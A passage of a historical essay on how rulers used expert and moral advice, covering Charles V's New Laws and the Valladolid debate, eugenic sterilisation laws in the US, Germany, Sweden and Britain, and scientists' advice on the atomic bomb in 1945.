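The clause that mattered most to the colonists phased out the encomienda. No governor could make new grants, and when a holder died, his workers passed to the crown instead of to his family. The crown could then collect their tribute, with a modest allowance for the widow and children if they needed one. This was advice about ends, since Charles was giving up a way of rewarding the men who had conquered the Americas for him. He also stood to gain, because the clause would have prevented a hereditary nobility from forming thousands of miles away, beyond his control.

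Colonists in Peru took up arms against the viceroy, Blasco Núñez Vela, who insisted on enforcing the laws. Their leader was Gonzalo Pizarro, a brother of the man who had conquered the country, and one of his commanders suggested that Pizarro make himself king. In October 1545 Charles revoked the inheritance clause. Three months later the rebels killed the viceroy in battle. The crown regained Peru only after it sent a cleric, Pedro de la Gasca, with full powers to negotiate, and Pizarro's own officers surrendered Panama and the fleet to La Gasca.

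Charles withdrew the clause because armed settlers could retaliate against him for it, while the people it protected had no such power. Nobody had persuaded him that it was unjust. He had accepted moral advice and enacted it, then within three years reversed the part that was most politically damaging to him.

The clause might not have worked as its supporters hoped anyway. Yeager argues that the restrictions on encomenderos gave them an incentive to use up their workers faster. A colonist would have less reason to keep his workers alive if they were going to pass to the king instead of his son. Las Casas would presumably have wanted to solve this by ending private control immediately, but Charles would have been even less able to enforce that.

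### Las Casas against Sepúlveda at Valladolid

In April 1550 Charles ordered a halt to new conquests while a panel of theologians and officials considered whether such conquests were just. The panel met at Valladolid that August to hear Las Casas, now a bishop, and Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a scholar of Aristotle.

Sepúlveda had defended the conquest in a book written around 1544 but could not get it printed in Spain. Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes (2023), in their *Introduction* to his writings on the subject, attribute this to Las Casas and a group of Dominican theologians, who worked to deny him a licence. In 1539 Charles had stopped Dominican friars from discussing his title to the Americas, and within a decade Dominicans were using the same kind of control against Sepúlveda.

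In the first session, Sepúlveda spoke for about three hours, and Las Casas then read from a manuscript for five days in Sepúlveda's absence. Domingo de Soto, a Salamanca theologian and one of the fourteen judges, had to prepare a summary so that everyone could follow the case. According to Glanville and colleagues' edition of the papers, *Contained Herein Is a Debate or Disputation*, Sepúlveda then answered twelve objections he found in the summary, and Las Casas wrote twelve much longer replies before the panel met again in April 1551.

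Sepúlveda's case had four main parts:

- The peoples of the Americas were natural slaves in Aristotle's sense, unable to govern themselves, and would benefit from the rule of wiser men.
- Idolatry and human sacrifice broke natural law, which binds everyone, and Christians could punish such crimes.
- War would rescue the innocent people whom local rulers would otherwise sacrifice.
- Missionaries could preach more easily and safely once soldiers had brought a country under control.

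He found a precedent in the Bible, where God orders the Israelites to destroy the idolatrous peoples of Canaan. He said he proposed only to subdue the peoples of the Americas, not to destroy them.

Las Casas answered that God had given that command about a few particular nations, so it did not create a general rule. Christ had told his followers to win people over by preaching. Las Casas then asked whether Sepúlveda knew of a way to fight a war without killing anybody and, if not, how many people he was willing to see killed, robbed or driven into the mountains. The question exposed a weakness in Sepúlveda's argument, because the case for war as a rescue depends on how many people the rescuers kill.

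He also disputed Sepúlveda's use of Aristotle. According to Shilliam's *The Valladolid Debate*, Las Casas pointed out that some of the people Europeans called barbarians had reason and simply had not yet heard of Christ. In a passage of his defence that Salem Press reprints, he lists the kingdoms, great cities, judges, laws and commerce he had found in the Americas. People incapable of governing themselves could not have produced these. But he did not reject the idea of natural slavery altogether. He thought natural slaves existed, though very rarely.

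Las Casas's boldest argument concerned human sacrifice, which most Spaniards regarded as proof of savagery. He replied that people who offer their god a human life are offering the most valuable thing they have, so the practice was evidence of religious feeling rather than of a lack of reason. This answers the charge of irrationality better than it answers the claim that the victims needed help.

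The two men agreed that the purpose of Spanish rule was to convert the people of the Americas. Las Casas maintained that peaceful preaching was the only sound basis for the king's authority there. He presented his advice as the way to save Charles's title, and called anyone who based that title on conquest disloyal. In that respect he was advising on means, though the crown would have had to give up a great deal to follow his advice.

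### Why there was no verdict

The judges left no known collective decision. They were to give their opinions separately in writing, and History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People* reports that at least one did not deliver his until 1557. Most of the opinions have never been found. Sepúlveda and Las Casas each claimed to have won.

The theologians on the panel probably disagreed. Carranza had taught that Christians could not force a people to listen to preaching if the whole community refused. Cano thought a whole community would hardly ever refuse, because some people would want to hear the missionaries and tyrants would be stopping them, and he allowed war to defend those people. Soto's position was ambiguous and changed over the years. A ruling for either side would also have been awkward for the crown. Upholding Las Casas would have cast doubt on the conquests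 Spain had already made, while upholding Sepúlveda would have endorsed a view of Indigenous people that was hard to reconcile with Charles's own laws, which called them free vassals.

With no verdict, the two sides kept arguing. Las Casas published the papers in Seville in 1552 without a licence, and Sepúlveda denounced the book to the Inquisition. Conquests also continued. On 13 July 1573 Charles's son Philip II issued general orders on the discovery, settlement and pacification of the Indies. They replaced the word "conquest" with "pacification" and told Spaniards to win people over peacefully where they could. Las Casas had objected to the word "conquest" for decades, but he had wanted the conquests themselves to stop.

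### What changed for Indigenous people

The ban on enslaving Indigenous people and the principle that officials should set a moderate limit on tribute both survived the repeal of 1545. Enforcement depended on who was in charge. In Central America, where the New Laws had created a new high court, the magistrates who governed took opposite sides on abolishing slavery and reforming the encomienda. Many encomenderos refused to comply. As bishop of Chiapas in southern Mexico, Las Casas tried to apply pressure by withholding the last rites from colonists whose cruelty appalled him. Later rulers also made exceptions to the ban, as when Philip III legalised the enslavement of rebels in Chile in 1608.

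Where slavery did end, forced labour usually took its place. The ban did not rule out other kinds of coerced labour, as Gabriel Paquette notes in a history of European empires excerpted in Perlego's *Encomienda System*. In Paraguay the crown outlawed Indigenous slavery because it was depopulating the colony, and replaced it with two types of encomienda. *Coerced Labor and Free Peasantry* (Pastore, 1990) describes one of these as both restricting slavery and partly disguising it.

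In Mexico the encomienda gradually gave way to the repartimiento, under which colonists applied to the government for workers. The Eye Huatulco's *Encomienda and the Caste System in Mexico* (2025) describes this as forced labour for low pay, which the authorities eventually limited to mining precious metals and to essential industries such as food and textiles. Workers were paid, and no single colonist controlled their lives, but they still could not refuse to go. In Yucatán the encomienda itself lasted until the 1780s, more than two centuries after Charles had tried to let it die out.

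### Real restraint or moral cover

One reading of this history is that moral argument restrained the empire. Charles spent weeks listening to friars he could have ignored. He freed slaves on paper, stopped new conquests for a time and risked losing Peru. Yeager's economic work gives this reading some support, since the crown's limits on encomenderos cost it revenue, and a ruler who cared only about income would have had reason to choose differently.

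On the other reading, the consultations eased the crown's conscience while the exploitation continued. Batchelder and Sanchez (2012), in *The encomienda and the optimizing imperialist*, note that Spanish authorities knew the encomienda was helping to destroy Indigenous populations, yet the crown kept introducing its most destructive form in newly conquered territory. They argue that the institution made the crown richer than the available alternatives would have, because distant colonies were so hard to control. If they are right, the crown gave up revenue to keep hold of the empire, and the loss is weak evidence that the king acted from conscience.

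The record favours the second reading where the crown's interests conflicted with its professed morals, which is where the two readings are easiest to tell apart. Charles silenced the theologians when they questioned his title and gave up the inheritance clause when it threatened his hold on Peru. The measures that lasted tended to suit him. He had a practical reason to protect his subjects' lives, since they paid him tribute, and the ban on slavery weakened colonists he already distrusted.

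The halt to new conquests in 1550 is the best evidence that Charles V's moral concern was sincere, because those conquests would have brought in new revenue. He also had another motive, since the revolt in Peru had just shown him what ambitious conquerors could do with an army. But he could have stopped the expeditions without asking a panel of theologians whether they were sinful, so some of his concern was probably sincere. Las Casas seems to have understood that this concern had limits, and he regularly told the king that justice would also make him richer and more secure.

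## Expert support for compulsory sterilisation, 1907–1970s

Taizong and Charles V did the most harm when they rejected or abandoned good advice. In the twentieth century, governments in the United States, Germany and Scandinavia did great harm by following advice from doctors and scientists. They sterilised several hundred thousand people, most of them without meaningful consent.

The stated purpose of the American laws was to benefit the patients as well as the public. Virginia's board, for example, had to find that the operation would promote the patient's own welfare. The patients' interests are therefore a fair standard for judging the advice, and by that standard it was very bad.

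### What eugenics claimed and who accepted it

The English polymath Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving a population's biological quality by influencing who has children. According to Hansen and King's *Eugenic Ideas, Political Interests, and Policy Variance* (2001), the core claims of eugenics were that blindness, deafness and many mental conditions were largely or entirely hereditary, and that governments could use this knowledge to shape policy. Many eugenicists also believed that people with these conditions had more children than everyone else, and that whole nations were declining as a result. Doctors and officials used the terms "feeble-minded" and "mental defective" for people with intellectual disabilities, and often for poor people whose behaviour they disliked.

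Eugenics had scientific standing. *Race biology*, a history of the subject in the Nordic countries, describes it as a legitimate branch of applied genetics in the first half of the twentieth century. The American Breeders' Association set up a committee on how to cut off "defective germ-plasm", meaning bad heredity. Van Wagenen's *Preliminary Report of the Committee of the Eugenic Section* names the US Secretary of Agriculture as the association's president. The Carnegie Institution of Washington ran the Eugenics Record Office, a research centre in New York State that collected family histories.

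Doctors gave eugenics much of its authority without testing it. Eby (2025), in *Expertise and the "new science" of eugenics*, read 109 articles published in three American medical journals between 1907 and 1927. None used original data to show that the population was deteriorating or that eugenic measures would work. Doctors relied on statisticians and sociologists, who gained influence from the doctors' support. Eby calls this "expertise laundering", because a weak claim came to look well established once enough respectable professions had endorsed it. Eugenics also offered medicine a larger public role after a critical report in 1910 had led to the closure of a third of American medical schools. Three journals cannot represent all doctors, but Eby's account helps explain how a legislator could hear the same advice from several kinds of expert, none of whom had checked it.

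### From Indiana to Virginia

Indiana passed the first eugenic sterilisation law in 1907. The text in Clio's *1907 Indiana Eugenics Law* opens by stating that heredity plays a most important part in transmitting crime, "idiocy" and "imbecility", then authorises institutions to appoint a "committee of experts" of two physicians to examine inmates. Before the law passed, a doctor named Harry Sharp had already sterilised male prisoners at the state reformatory without legal authority. The University of Vermont gives estimates ranging from 175 to 800 men.

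Indiana's governor halted sterilisations in 1909, and the state's Supreme Court struck down the law in 1921 because it denied inmates due process. A second law allowed sterilisation again from 1927 until 1974. The Indiana Historical Bureau puts the total number of people sterilised in the state at about 2,500.

Harry Laughlin, who ran the Eugenics Record Office, published a model law in 1922 to help states avoid such defeats in court. It covered the feeble-minded, the insane, criminals, epileptics, alcoholics and people who were blind, deaf or deformed. According to *Kallmann Syndrome*, a history of one eugenicist's career, it also covered "indigent persons", so poverty could be grounds for sterilisation.

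Virginia's law grew out of a doctor's legal troubles, which Lombardo (1985) reconstructed in *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* from private letters and official minutes. Albert Priddy, superintendent of the state's Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, had been sterilising women there without clear legal authority. In 1917 George Mallory, whose wife and daughter had been sterilised, wrote to demand the return of another daughter. "I am a humanbeen as well as you are," he told Priddy, who threatened to have him arrested. The family sued and lost, but the judge warned Priddy to stop the sterilisations until the law changed.

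Priddy's first sterilisation bill won a single vote, and legislators laughed at it. In 1923 the governor told hospital administrators that the state's finances were critical. The administrators proposed sterilising patients so that institutions could discharge them and spend less. Aubrey Strode, a lawyer and friend of Priddy, drafted a new bill that borrowed from Laughlin's model, and it passed in 1924 with two votes against. Lombardo attributes its success to the recession rather than to the theory of heredity, which the public still did not generally accept.

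### Carrie Buck in court

Priddy and Strode wanted a court to approve the law before anyone used it, so they arranged a test case. They chose Carrie Buck, an eighteen-year-old whose foster parents had sent her to the Colony after she became pregnant. According to Lombardo, her foster mother's nephew had raped her.

The state had to show that Carrie was feeble-minded and likely to have children like herself. Laughlin gave written evidence that her condition was hereditary. He had never examined her and relied on a description that Priddy had sent him. A witness called her antisocial for writing notes to boys at school. But her school records showed that she had advanced to the sixth grade and that one teacher had described her conduct and lessons as very good. A social worker testified that Carrie's daughter seemed slow, but the baby was less than eight months old.

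Her lawyer, Irving Whitehead, could have challenged this evidence but called no witnesses. He was an old friend of Strode's and a former director of the Colony. While her appeals were under way, he and Strode told the Colony's board that the case was in "admirable shape" to go to the US Supreme Court.

The Court upheld the law in 1927 by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". According to the US National Archives' notes to the *Deposition of Harry H. Laughlin* (1925) on DocsTeach, the Colony sterilised Carrie Buck that October, and Virginia sterilised an estimated 8,300 people under the law by 1972. Twenty states passed sterilisation laws in the decade after the ruling, most of them close copies of Virginia's. Lombardo gives a national total of about 60,000 people sterilised.

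### Germany and Sweden

Germany's Nazi government enacted a sterilisation law on 14 July 1933 and began enforcing it in January 1934. The law also drew on Laughlin's model. "Genetic health courts", each made up of a judge and two doctors, ordered the operations. Ernst Rüdin, a leading psychiatrist, helped write the official commentary on the law. Historians usually estimate that Germany sterilised about 400,000 people.

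Democratic Sweden kept such a policy for decades. From 1935 to 1975 the law allowed sterilisation on medical advice without the patient's consent, according to *Our values and our historical understanding of psychiatrists*. Prominent Social Democrats, including Alva and Gunnar Myrdal, supported the policy while helping to design the welfare state. The usual figure for sterilisations under the Swedish laws is about 63,000. This overstates how many were compulsory, because many women asked for the operation, but others agreed only so that they could leave an institution.

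### What the experts got wrong about heredity

Most geneticists of the time thought that feeble-mindedness was caused by a single recessive factor, which a person had to inherit from both parents to have the condition. In 1917 Reginald Punnett, a Cambridge geneticist who supported eugenics, worked out what sterilisation could achieve if this was true.

If the factor has a frequency of *q* and people choose partners at random, a proportion *q*² of the population has the condition, while many more people carry one copy and appear unaffected. If nobody with the condition has children, the factor's frequency falls only to *q*/(1 + *q*) in the next generation, because carriers still pass it on. Reducing the condition from one person in a hundred (*q* = 0.1) to one in a thousand takes 22 generations, and reaching one in ten thousand takes another 68. Punnett concluded that eugenicists could expect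 no real progress towards eliminating the condition for about 8,000 years.

The statistician Ronald Fisher used the same arithmetic to argue for sterilisation. In the first generation *q* falls from 0.1 to about 0.091, which cuts the number of people affected by 17.4%. According to *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025), Britain's Eugenics Society centred its campaign on this figure in 1930. The society's president, Bernard Mallet, also asked Fisher to write "something technical and rather difficult to understand" for doctors who doubted the case for sterilisation.

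Doctors with experience of institutions attacked Fisher's figure. Frank Gill, who ran an institution in Lancashire, reported that very few inmates had parents whom a doctor would certify as defective. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold estimated that only about one certified person in twenty had a certified parent, so sterilising all such parents could reduce the number of certified people by 5% at most. The society soon dropped the figure from its pamphlets.

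The single-factor theory was also wrong, since intellectual disability has many causes and some are not hereditary. In a passage quoted in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*, Fisher called it "extremely rash" to assume that only one main factor was involved, but he continued to support sterilisation.

### The value judgement behind the advice

Better knowledge of genetics could not have settled whether the state should sterilise anyone. Even if a condition is hereditary, concluding that the government may stop people who have it from becoming parents also requires a moral judgement. Someone has to decide how much their wish for children matters compared with public money, and whether a disabled child's life would be worth living, and geneticists had no special knowledge of either question.

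Supporters often treated a moral judgement as if it followed from a medical finding. *The Sterilisation of the Unfit* (1913), a medical editorial, reported that doctors considered insanity and feeble-mindedness hereditary, then said that readers could readily agree that such conditions "should not be passed on". The editorial did acknowledge that sterilisation would take away an ancient natural right. Virginia's officials made no such acknowledgement in the case of Carrie Buck, whom they found likely to have "socially inadequate offspring". The phrase combines a prediction about her children with a judgement that such children were not worth having, and the officials presented both as a finding under "the laws of heredity".

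Judges made the same mistake when they deferred to experts. *The Sterilisation of Undesirable Citizens* (Maurice, 1922) quotes an English judge, Mr Justice Roche, who wanted doctors to study the sterilisation of certain offenders. Roche said that whether Parliament should pass such a measure depended on what "skilled persons" found about its feasibility and risks. But doctors already knew how to do the operation, and the harder question was whether the state had any right to order it. *Carrie Buck's Daughter* (Gould, 2016) reprints Holmes's argument that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes. Vaccination protects the person who receives it, whereas the operation left Carrie Buck permanently unable to have children, for the supposed benefit of others.

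The moral choice in these cases was hidden because experts stated it in technical language and officials treated it as a question for experts. The same can happen in other fields, such as when economists choose a discount rate, which sets how much weight a policy gives to future people.

### The dissenters

Some experts had doubts. Bristowe, in *Sterilization of the Unfit*, argued that British doctors knew too little about the causes of mental deficiency to ask for legislation. In the United States, several state courts had questioned the science before Carrie Buck's case. Only after the Supreme Court ruled against her did her lawyer, Whitehead, point out, in a petition for a rehearing, that competent medical authorities disputed the benefits of sterilisation. He had evidently known of this objection earlier but had not raised it when it might have helped her.

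The best-known professional criticism came in the mid-1930s from a committee of the American Neurological Association. Time's *Sterilization Flayed* reported the committee's finding that most sterilisation laws rested "more upon a desire to elevate the human race than upon proven facts". The committee's 1936 book, *Eugenical Sterilization*, reported that rates of each mental disease had changed little in twenty years, and that people with serious mental illness seldom married and had few children, which undercut the fear that they would outnumber everyone else.

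The neurologists also listed admired people whose parents had been mentally ill, including Hans Christian Andersen. This was an effective argument, but it defended those parents' right to have children on the grounds that they might produce geniuses, so it did not apply to parents whose children would be ordinary.

Roman Catholics were more likely to reject the moral premise. In a 1930 encyclical, Pope Pius XI condemned eugenic sterilisation and argued that governments had no such power over the bodies of innocent people. That objection would have held even if the geneticists had been right. The encyclical also condemned contraception, so few modern critics of sterilisation would accept all of its reasoning. Pierce Butler, the Supreme Court's only Catholic, was the only justice to vote for Carrie Buck. He gave no reasons, so nobody can be sure that his religion influenced him.

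### Why Britain did not act

Britain had a strong eugenics movement but never legalised eugenic sterilisation. In 1931 the Labour MP Archibald Church asked the House of Commons for leave to introduce a bill allowing the voluntary sterilisation of mental defectives. The House refused by 167 votes to 89, and 130 of the opponents were Labour members. Some MPs doubted that the people concerned could give informed consent, and many saw the bill as an attack on the working class.

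The Eugenics Society then turned to the civil service. Laurence Brock, a senior health official who supported its aims, helped secure a government committee on sterilisation with himself as chairman. Fisher, who had advised the society on its draft bill, was a member. The Brock Committee heard sixty witnesses and in January 1934 unanimously recommended legalising voluntary sterilisation. According to Hansard (1934), the official record of Parliament, the proposal covered three groups: people with mental defects or a history of mental disorder, people with serious hereditary physical disabilities, and healthy people likely to pass on a mental condition. The patient would have to apply, two doctors would have to recommend the operation, and the health minister would have to approve it.

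The committee's unanimity is weak evidence that its advice was sound, since committed supporters had helped choose its members. But the advice was much milder than the American and German laws, and some disabled people wanted to be sterilised. Aylward and McGuire found 47 enquiries about sterilisation in the Eugenics Society's files from 1930 to 1936. Nine came from people who considered themselves disabled and did not want to pass on their condition. One was a father of six with malformed hands and feet, whose youngest child had a similar condition. He could not afford a private surgeon, so members of the society paid for the operation. They later used his story as propaganda and drafted a letter to the newspapers for him to sign.

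But consent could mean very little for someone in an institution. Carrie Buck's foster parents had told Priddy that they would take her back if he sterilised her. A British patient who hoped to go home might have faced similar pressure, and requiring the patient to apply would not have removed it.

The health minister, Hilton Young, told campaigners that the proposals had persuaded him, and privately asked an MP to gather votes for a motion supporting them. Yet he would not introduce a bill. According to Hansen and King, he worried about opposition to the proposals and thought the public was not ready. Labour and the Catholic Church opposed sterilisation, and the Conservatives could not risk offending their own working-class voters. Germany's law later helped to discredit the British campaign, but Parliament had rejected sterilisation before the Nazis took power.

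Young accepted the advice but did not act on it because he feared the reaction, so his decision showed political caution rather than wisdom. The Labour MPs whose reaction he feared had better reasons. They had asked who would bear the burden of the policy and whether those people could freely refuse, questions about values that the experts had largely neglected. In Britain, those objections had enough votes behind them to matter. A labour movement did not guarantee such opposition, since Sweden's Social Democrats were among the policy's supporters.

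### Would better science have prevented it?

One could object that eugenics was bad science, and so reveals little about what rulers would do with better advisers. This is largely right in Carrie Buck's case. Virginia's law applied only to people likely to pass on a hereditary defect, and a competent, honest examiner would have found no good evidence that she was one of them.

The reply is less convincing for the policy as a whole. Legislators could not easily tell that the science was bad, because its supporters held the posts and titles that normally identify a reliable expert. Accurate criticism was available, but it did not always change the experts' recommendations. Punnett supported eugenics despite his own calculation, and Fisher supported sterilisation despite his doubts about the single-factor theory.

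Hugh Molson, the MP who moved the 1934 motion in favour of the Brock Committee's proposals, cited a study attributing 29% of cases of mental deficiency to heredity alone, 9% to environment alone and 62% to both. He then argued that mentally defective people should not have children even if heredity was not the main cause, because they would make bad parents. A better geneticist could have corrected his figures without weakening this argument for sterilisation, which did not depend on them.

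Better science might have strengthened the case for compulsion. If doctors could have predicted with certainty which children would inherit a disability, supporters would have had a more accurate list of people to sterilise. An adviser who reasoned well about ethics could have told Virginia's legislators that they still had to decide whether sterilising those people was right. But the legislators had laughed at Priddy's first bill and passed his second when the state was short of money, and nothing in Lombardo's account suggests that they wanted such advice.

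## Scientists' advice on the atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1945–1950

The physicists who advised the American government on nuclear weapons relied on far sounder science than the eugenicists, and some of them raised moral objections openly. They advised on two decisions, the use of atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 and President Harry Truman's order in January 1950 to work on the hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon that releases energy by fusing hydrogen nuclei. J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, who gave advice on both, supported using the atomic bomb in 1945 but opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Truman had their reasons for opposing the hydrogen bomb in writing, but the objections of scientists who disagreed with them in 1945 never reached him.

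### What the Scientific Panel was asked

Truman became president in April 1945, when Franklin Roosevelt died. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) dates Truman's first full briefing on the bomb to 25 April. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, gave the briefing with General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the secret programme to build the weapon. Groves expected the first bomb to be ready around 1 August and wrote that the target had always been Japan.

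Stimson set up the Interim Committee in May to advise on nuclear policy. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Interim Committee* (2014), its official function was to study "temporary war controls and later publicity", among other matters, but its members also discussed how to use the bomb. They were mostly officials and science administrators. A Scientific Panel of four physicists assisted them: Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, Arthur Compton and Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory.

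The committee met on 31 May. Over lunch some members discussed demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese before using it on a city. They worried that the bomb might fail to explode, or that the Japanese might shoot down the aircraft or move American prisoners into the area, and dropped the idea. They agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant with many workers, closely surrounded by the workers' houses. By 6 June the committee's secretary had recorded a recommendation to attack without warning.

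The panel therefore gave its written advice on 16 June, after the committee had settled the main point. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, began by noting that they had been asked about the "initial use" of the weapon. They took this to include a demonstration, but the question did not cover whether the United States needed the bomb to end the war. They could suggest no demonstration likely to make Japan surrender and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

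On the same page, the panel said it had no special competence in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised. Yet whether there was an acceptable alternative depended on those problems, such as how close Japan was to surrender. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the panel had known almost nothing about the military situation in Japan. Its members had assumed an invasion was inevitable because officials had told them so.

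The panel also wanted the United States to tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, and to invite suggestions on how to cooperate. The Interim Committee recommended only that Truman inform Stalin at the coming Allied conference at Potsdam. On 24 July Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but gave no further details. The government thus accepted the part of the panel's advice that matched its existing plans and did very little about the rest.

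### The Franck Report

Seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck, made the most developed case against a surprise attack. In a report finished on 11 June 1945, they asked the government to treat the first use of the bomb as a matter of "long-range national policy rather than military expediency".

In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) rejected three ways the United States might hope to stay safe without an international agreement. Secrecy would fail because foreign physicists already knew the basic science. The United States could not control the world's uranium, because a country as large as Russia would have some of its own. Building more bombs than anyone else would not help, because an enemy afraid of being outnumbered would be tempted to strike first. The only other protection they could think of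 was to scatter the country's industry and the populations of its big cities.

The Franck Report predicted that an arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the weapon. It estimated that other nations might take three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten years to draw level. The Soviet Union, which Groves had thought might need twenty years, tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

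They drew two arguments from this forecast. If governments could agree to control nuclear weapons, a surprise attack on Japan would ruin the chance, because no one would trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it. It would be better to begin by demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If an agreement was out of reach, the United States should delay revealing the bomb for as long as it could, to lengthen its lead. Franck and colleagues stressed that the second argument held "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations". They did not rule out eventually bombing Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved.

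Most of this advice was about means. The government wanted the country to be secure, and Franck and colleagues argued that a surprise attack would make it less so. The advice also addressed a long-run question, and following it could have meant risking soldiers' lives that summer for the sake of people decades later. The report said little about those soldiers. When Compton forwarded it to Stimson's office, he objected that it had not considered how many lives a quick end to the war might save.

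Some of their other expectations were wrong. They doubted that Americans would support being the first to use such an indiscriminate weapon, but in a Gallup poll that August 85% approved. They also did not know that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. Stalin already had a bomb programme, although he greatly enlarged it after Hiroshima. He would have had little reason to see an American demonstration as a sign of openness.

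Project officials were so angry about the report that a censor inked out parts of every copy. Franck and colleagues had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb, and the censor changed the figure to a thousand. The censor also changed a statement that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone" to refer to military tactics instead. Ink completely covered the sentence after the explanation that fear of a German bomb had driven the work. An aide gave Stimson at least a summary of the arguments on 26 June, five days after the Interim Committee had reaffirmed its plan. There is no evidence that Truman saw the report.

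Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy and a member of the committee, changed his mind. On 27 June he asked for a preliminary warning to Japan, so that the United States could keep its standing as a "great humanitarian nation". Burr notes a disagreement over whether Bard ever raised this with Truman. Bard later denied that the two had met, and the White House appointment logs support his account.

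### A petition that never arrived and a poll with two readings

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, had helped persuade Roosevelt to start atomic research in 1939. In July 1945 he tried to reach the new president with a petition. In the first version, reproduced in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, he asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. This version gathered 59 signatures in Chicago. In a cover letter of 4 July to colleagues at other sites, he compared scientists who kept quiet to Germans who had not protested against the Nazis, and thought the scientists would have less excuse.

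Szilard then weakened the petition to win more support. The final text, Szilard (1945), *A Petition to the President of the United States*, is dated 17 July and has 70 signatures, including his own. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

Truman could have argued that he met the first of these conditions. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, which promised that Japanese soldiers could go home and live in peace. Japan's government did not accept them. The declaration did not mention the bomb or the emperor's future, the two points that might have mattered most in Tokyo. Joseph Grew, a former ambassador to Japan, had urged Truman in June to promise that the emperor could stay. Historians still disagree about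 whether that promise would have ended the war sooner.

Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who sent it to Groves through Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves held it until August, and one of Stimson's assistants then filed it as secret, so neither Stimson nor Truman read it. The same file contains lists, probably from 1945 and 1946, that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often record when they left the project. In his notes to the petition, Gene Dannen infers that officials used the lists to retaliate against the signers.

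Compton also had the Chicago laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, poll the staff. On 12 July, 150 scientists chose among five courses of action:

| Course of action | Votes |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way most effective in bringing a prompt surrender at the least cost in American lives | 23 |
| Give a "military demonstration" in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 |
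| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in the war | 16 |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in the war | 3 |

Only 15% chose the course closest to what the government did, but 87% chose one of the first three, all of which allowed eventual full use of the bomb. The second option, a military demonstration in Japan, was the most popular. It was ambiguous, since it could have meant bombing an isolated naval base or a city with a factory. Compton told Nichols that this option was the favourite and that he agreed with it. An official who read this with the Interim Committee's target in mind might have concluded that the scientists supported the existing plan.

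In 1945, then, most of the failures came before Truman could accept or reject the dissenting scientists' advice. He did not ask for their views, and the officials between them and him had already made up their minds. Nobody can say how he would have responded to the Franck Report or the petition.

### Kyoto

One moral intervention from the top of the War Department did succeed that summer. On 10 and 11 May the Target Committee, a group of officers and scientists, met in Oppenheimer's office and put Kyoto first on its list of targets. The city had about a million people and many factories. The committee also saw a psychological advantage in choosing an intellectual centre, because its inhabitants would be better able to appreciate the weapon's significance.

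On 30 May Stimson refused to let Groves target Kyoto, partly because it was the former capital and a centre of Japanese culture. Groves kept trying to restore it to the list. On 6 June Stimson told Truman that he did not want the United States to get a reputation for "outdoing Hitler in atrocities". He also told him he was worried that the air force would destroy so much of Japan that the new weapon would have no proper background against which to show its strength. Truman laughed and said he understood.

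Stimson raised Kyoto again at Potsdam on 24 July. This time he also gave a strategic reason, that bombing the city might make the Japanese so bitter that they would side with the Russians after the war. Truman agreed emphatically. Malloy's *Four Days in May* describes the order issued the next day as the closest thing to a presidential directive on using the bomb. The order listed four target cities. Kyoto was not among them, and Nagasaki was a late addition.

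Stimson's motives remain uncertain. The historian Alex Wellerstein showed on his blog in July 2023 that Stimson had not spent his honeymoon in Kyoto, contrary to a popular explanation. Stimson succeeded because he had direct access to the president and authority over Groves, and because he asked for a change that left the rest of the plan intact. The change probably saved many lives, since Kyoto was much larger than Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

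It may also have misled Truman. On 25 July he wrote in his diary that the target would be "a purely military one" and that soldiers and sailors would die, not women and children. Wellerstein (2025) argues in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Truman's decision was different from the one people usually attribute to him. According to *The Burden of the Bomb*, The Cipher Brief's review of the book, Wellerstein thinks Truman believed he was protecting civilians by choosing Hiroshima and Nagasaki over Kyoto. On 10 August, after both cities had been bombed, Truman stopped further atomic attacks and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

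If Wellerstein is right, Truman might have decided differently had someone told him plainly who lived in Hiroshima, but no one did. Truman could have asked, though, and he knew that American bombers had been burning Japanese cities for months. He let those raids continue until the surrender. Burr reports another interpretation, that Truman deceived himself about the targets. If so, better information would have helped less.

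### The General Advisory Committee opposes the hydrogen bomb

Truman announced the Soviet atomic test on 23 September 1949. Many officials wanted to respond by building the hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super". The five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the nuclear programme. On 5 October one of its members, the former banker Lewis Strauss, recommended an all-out effort to build the Super. According to Time's *The Atom*, Strauss also urged the AEC to consult its General Advisory Committee, the panel of scientists that Congress had created for such questions.

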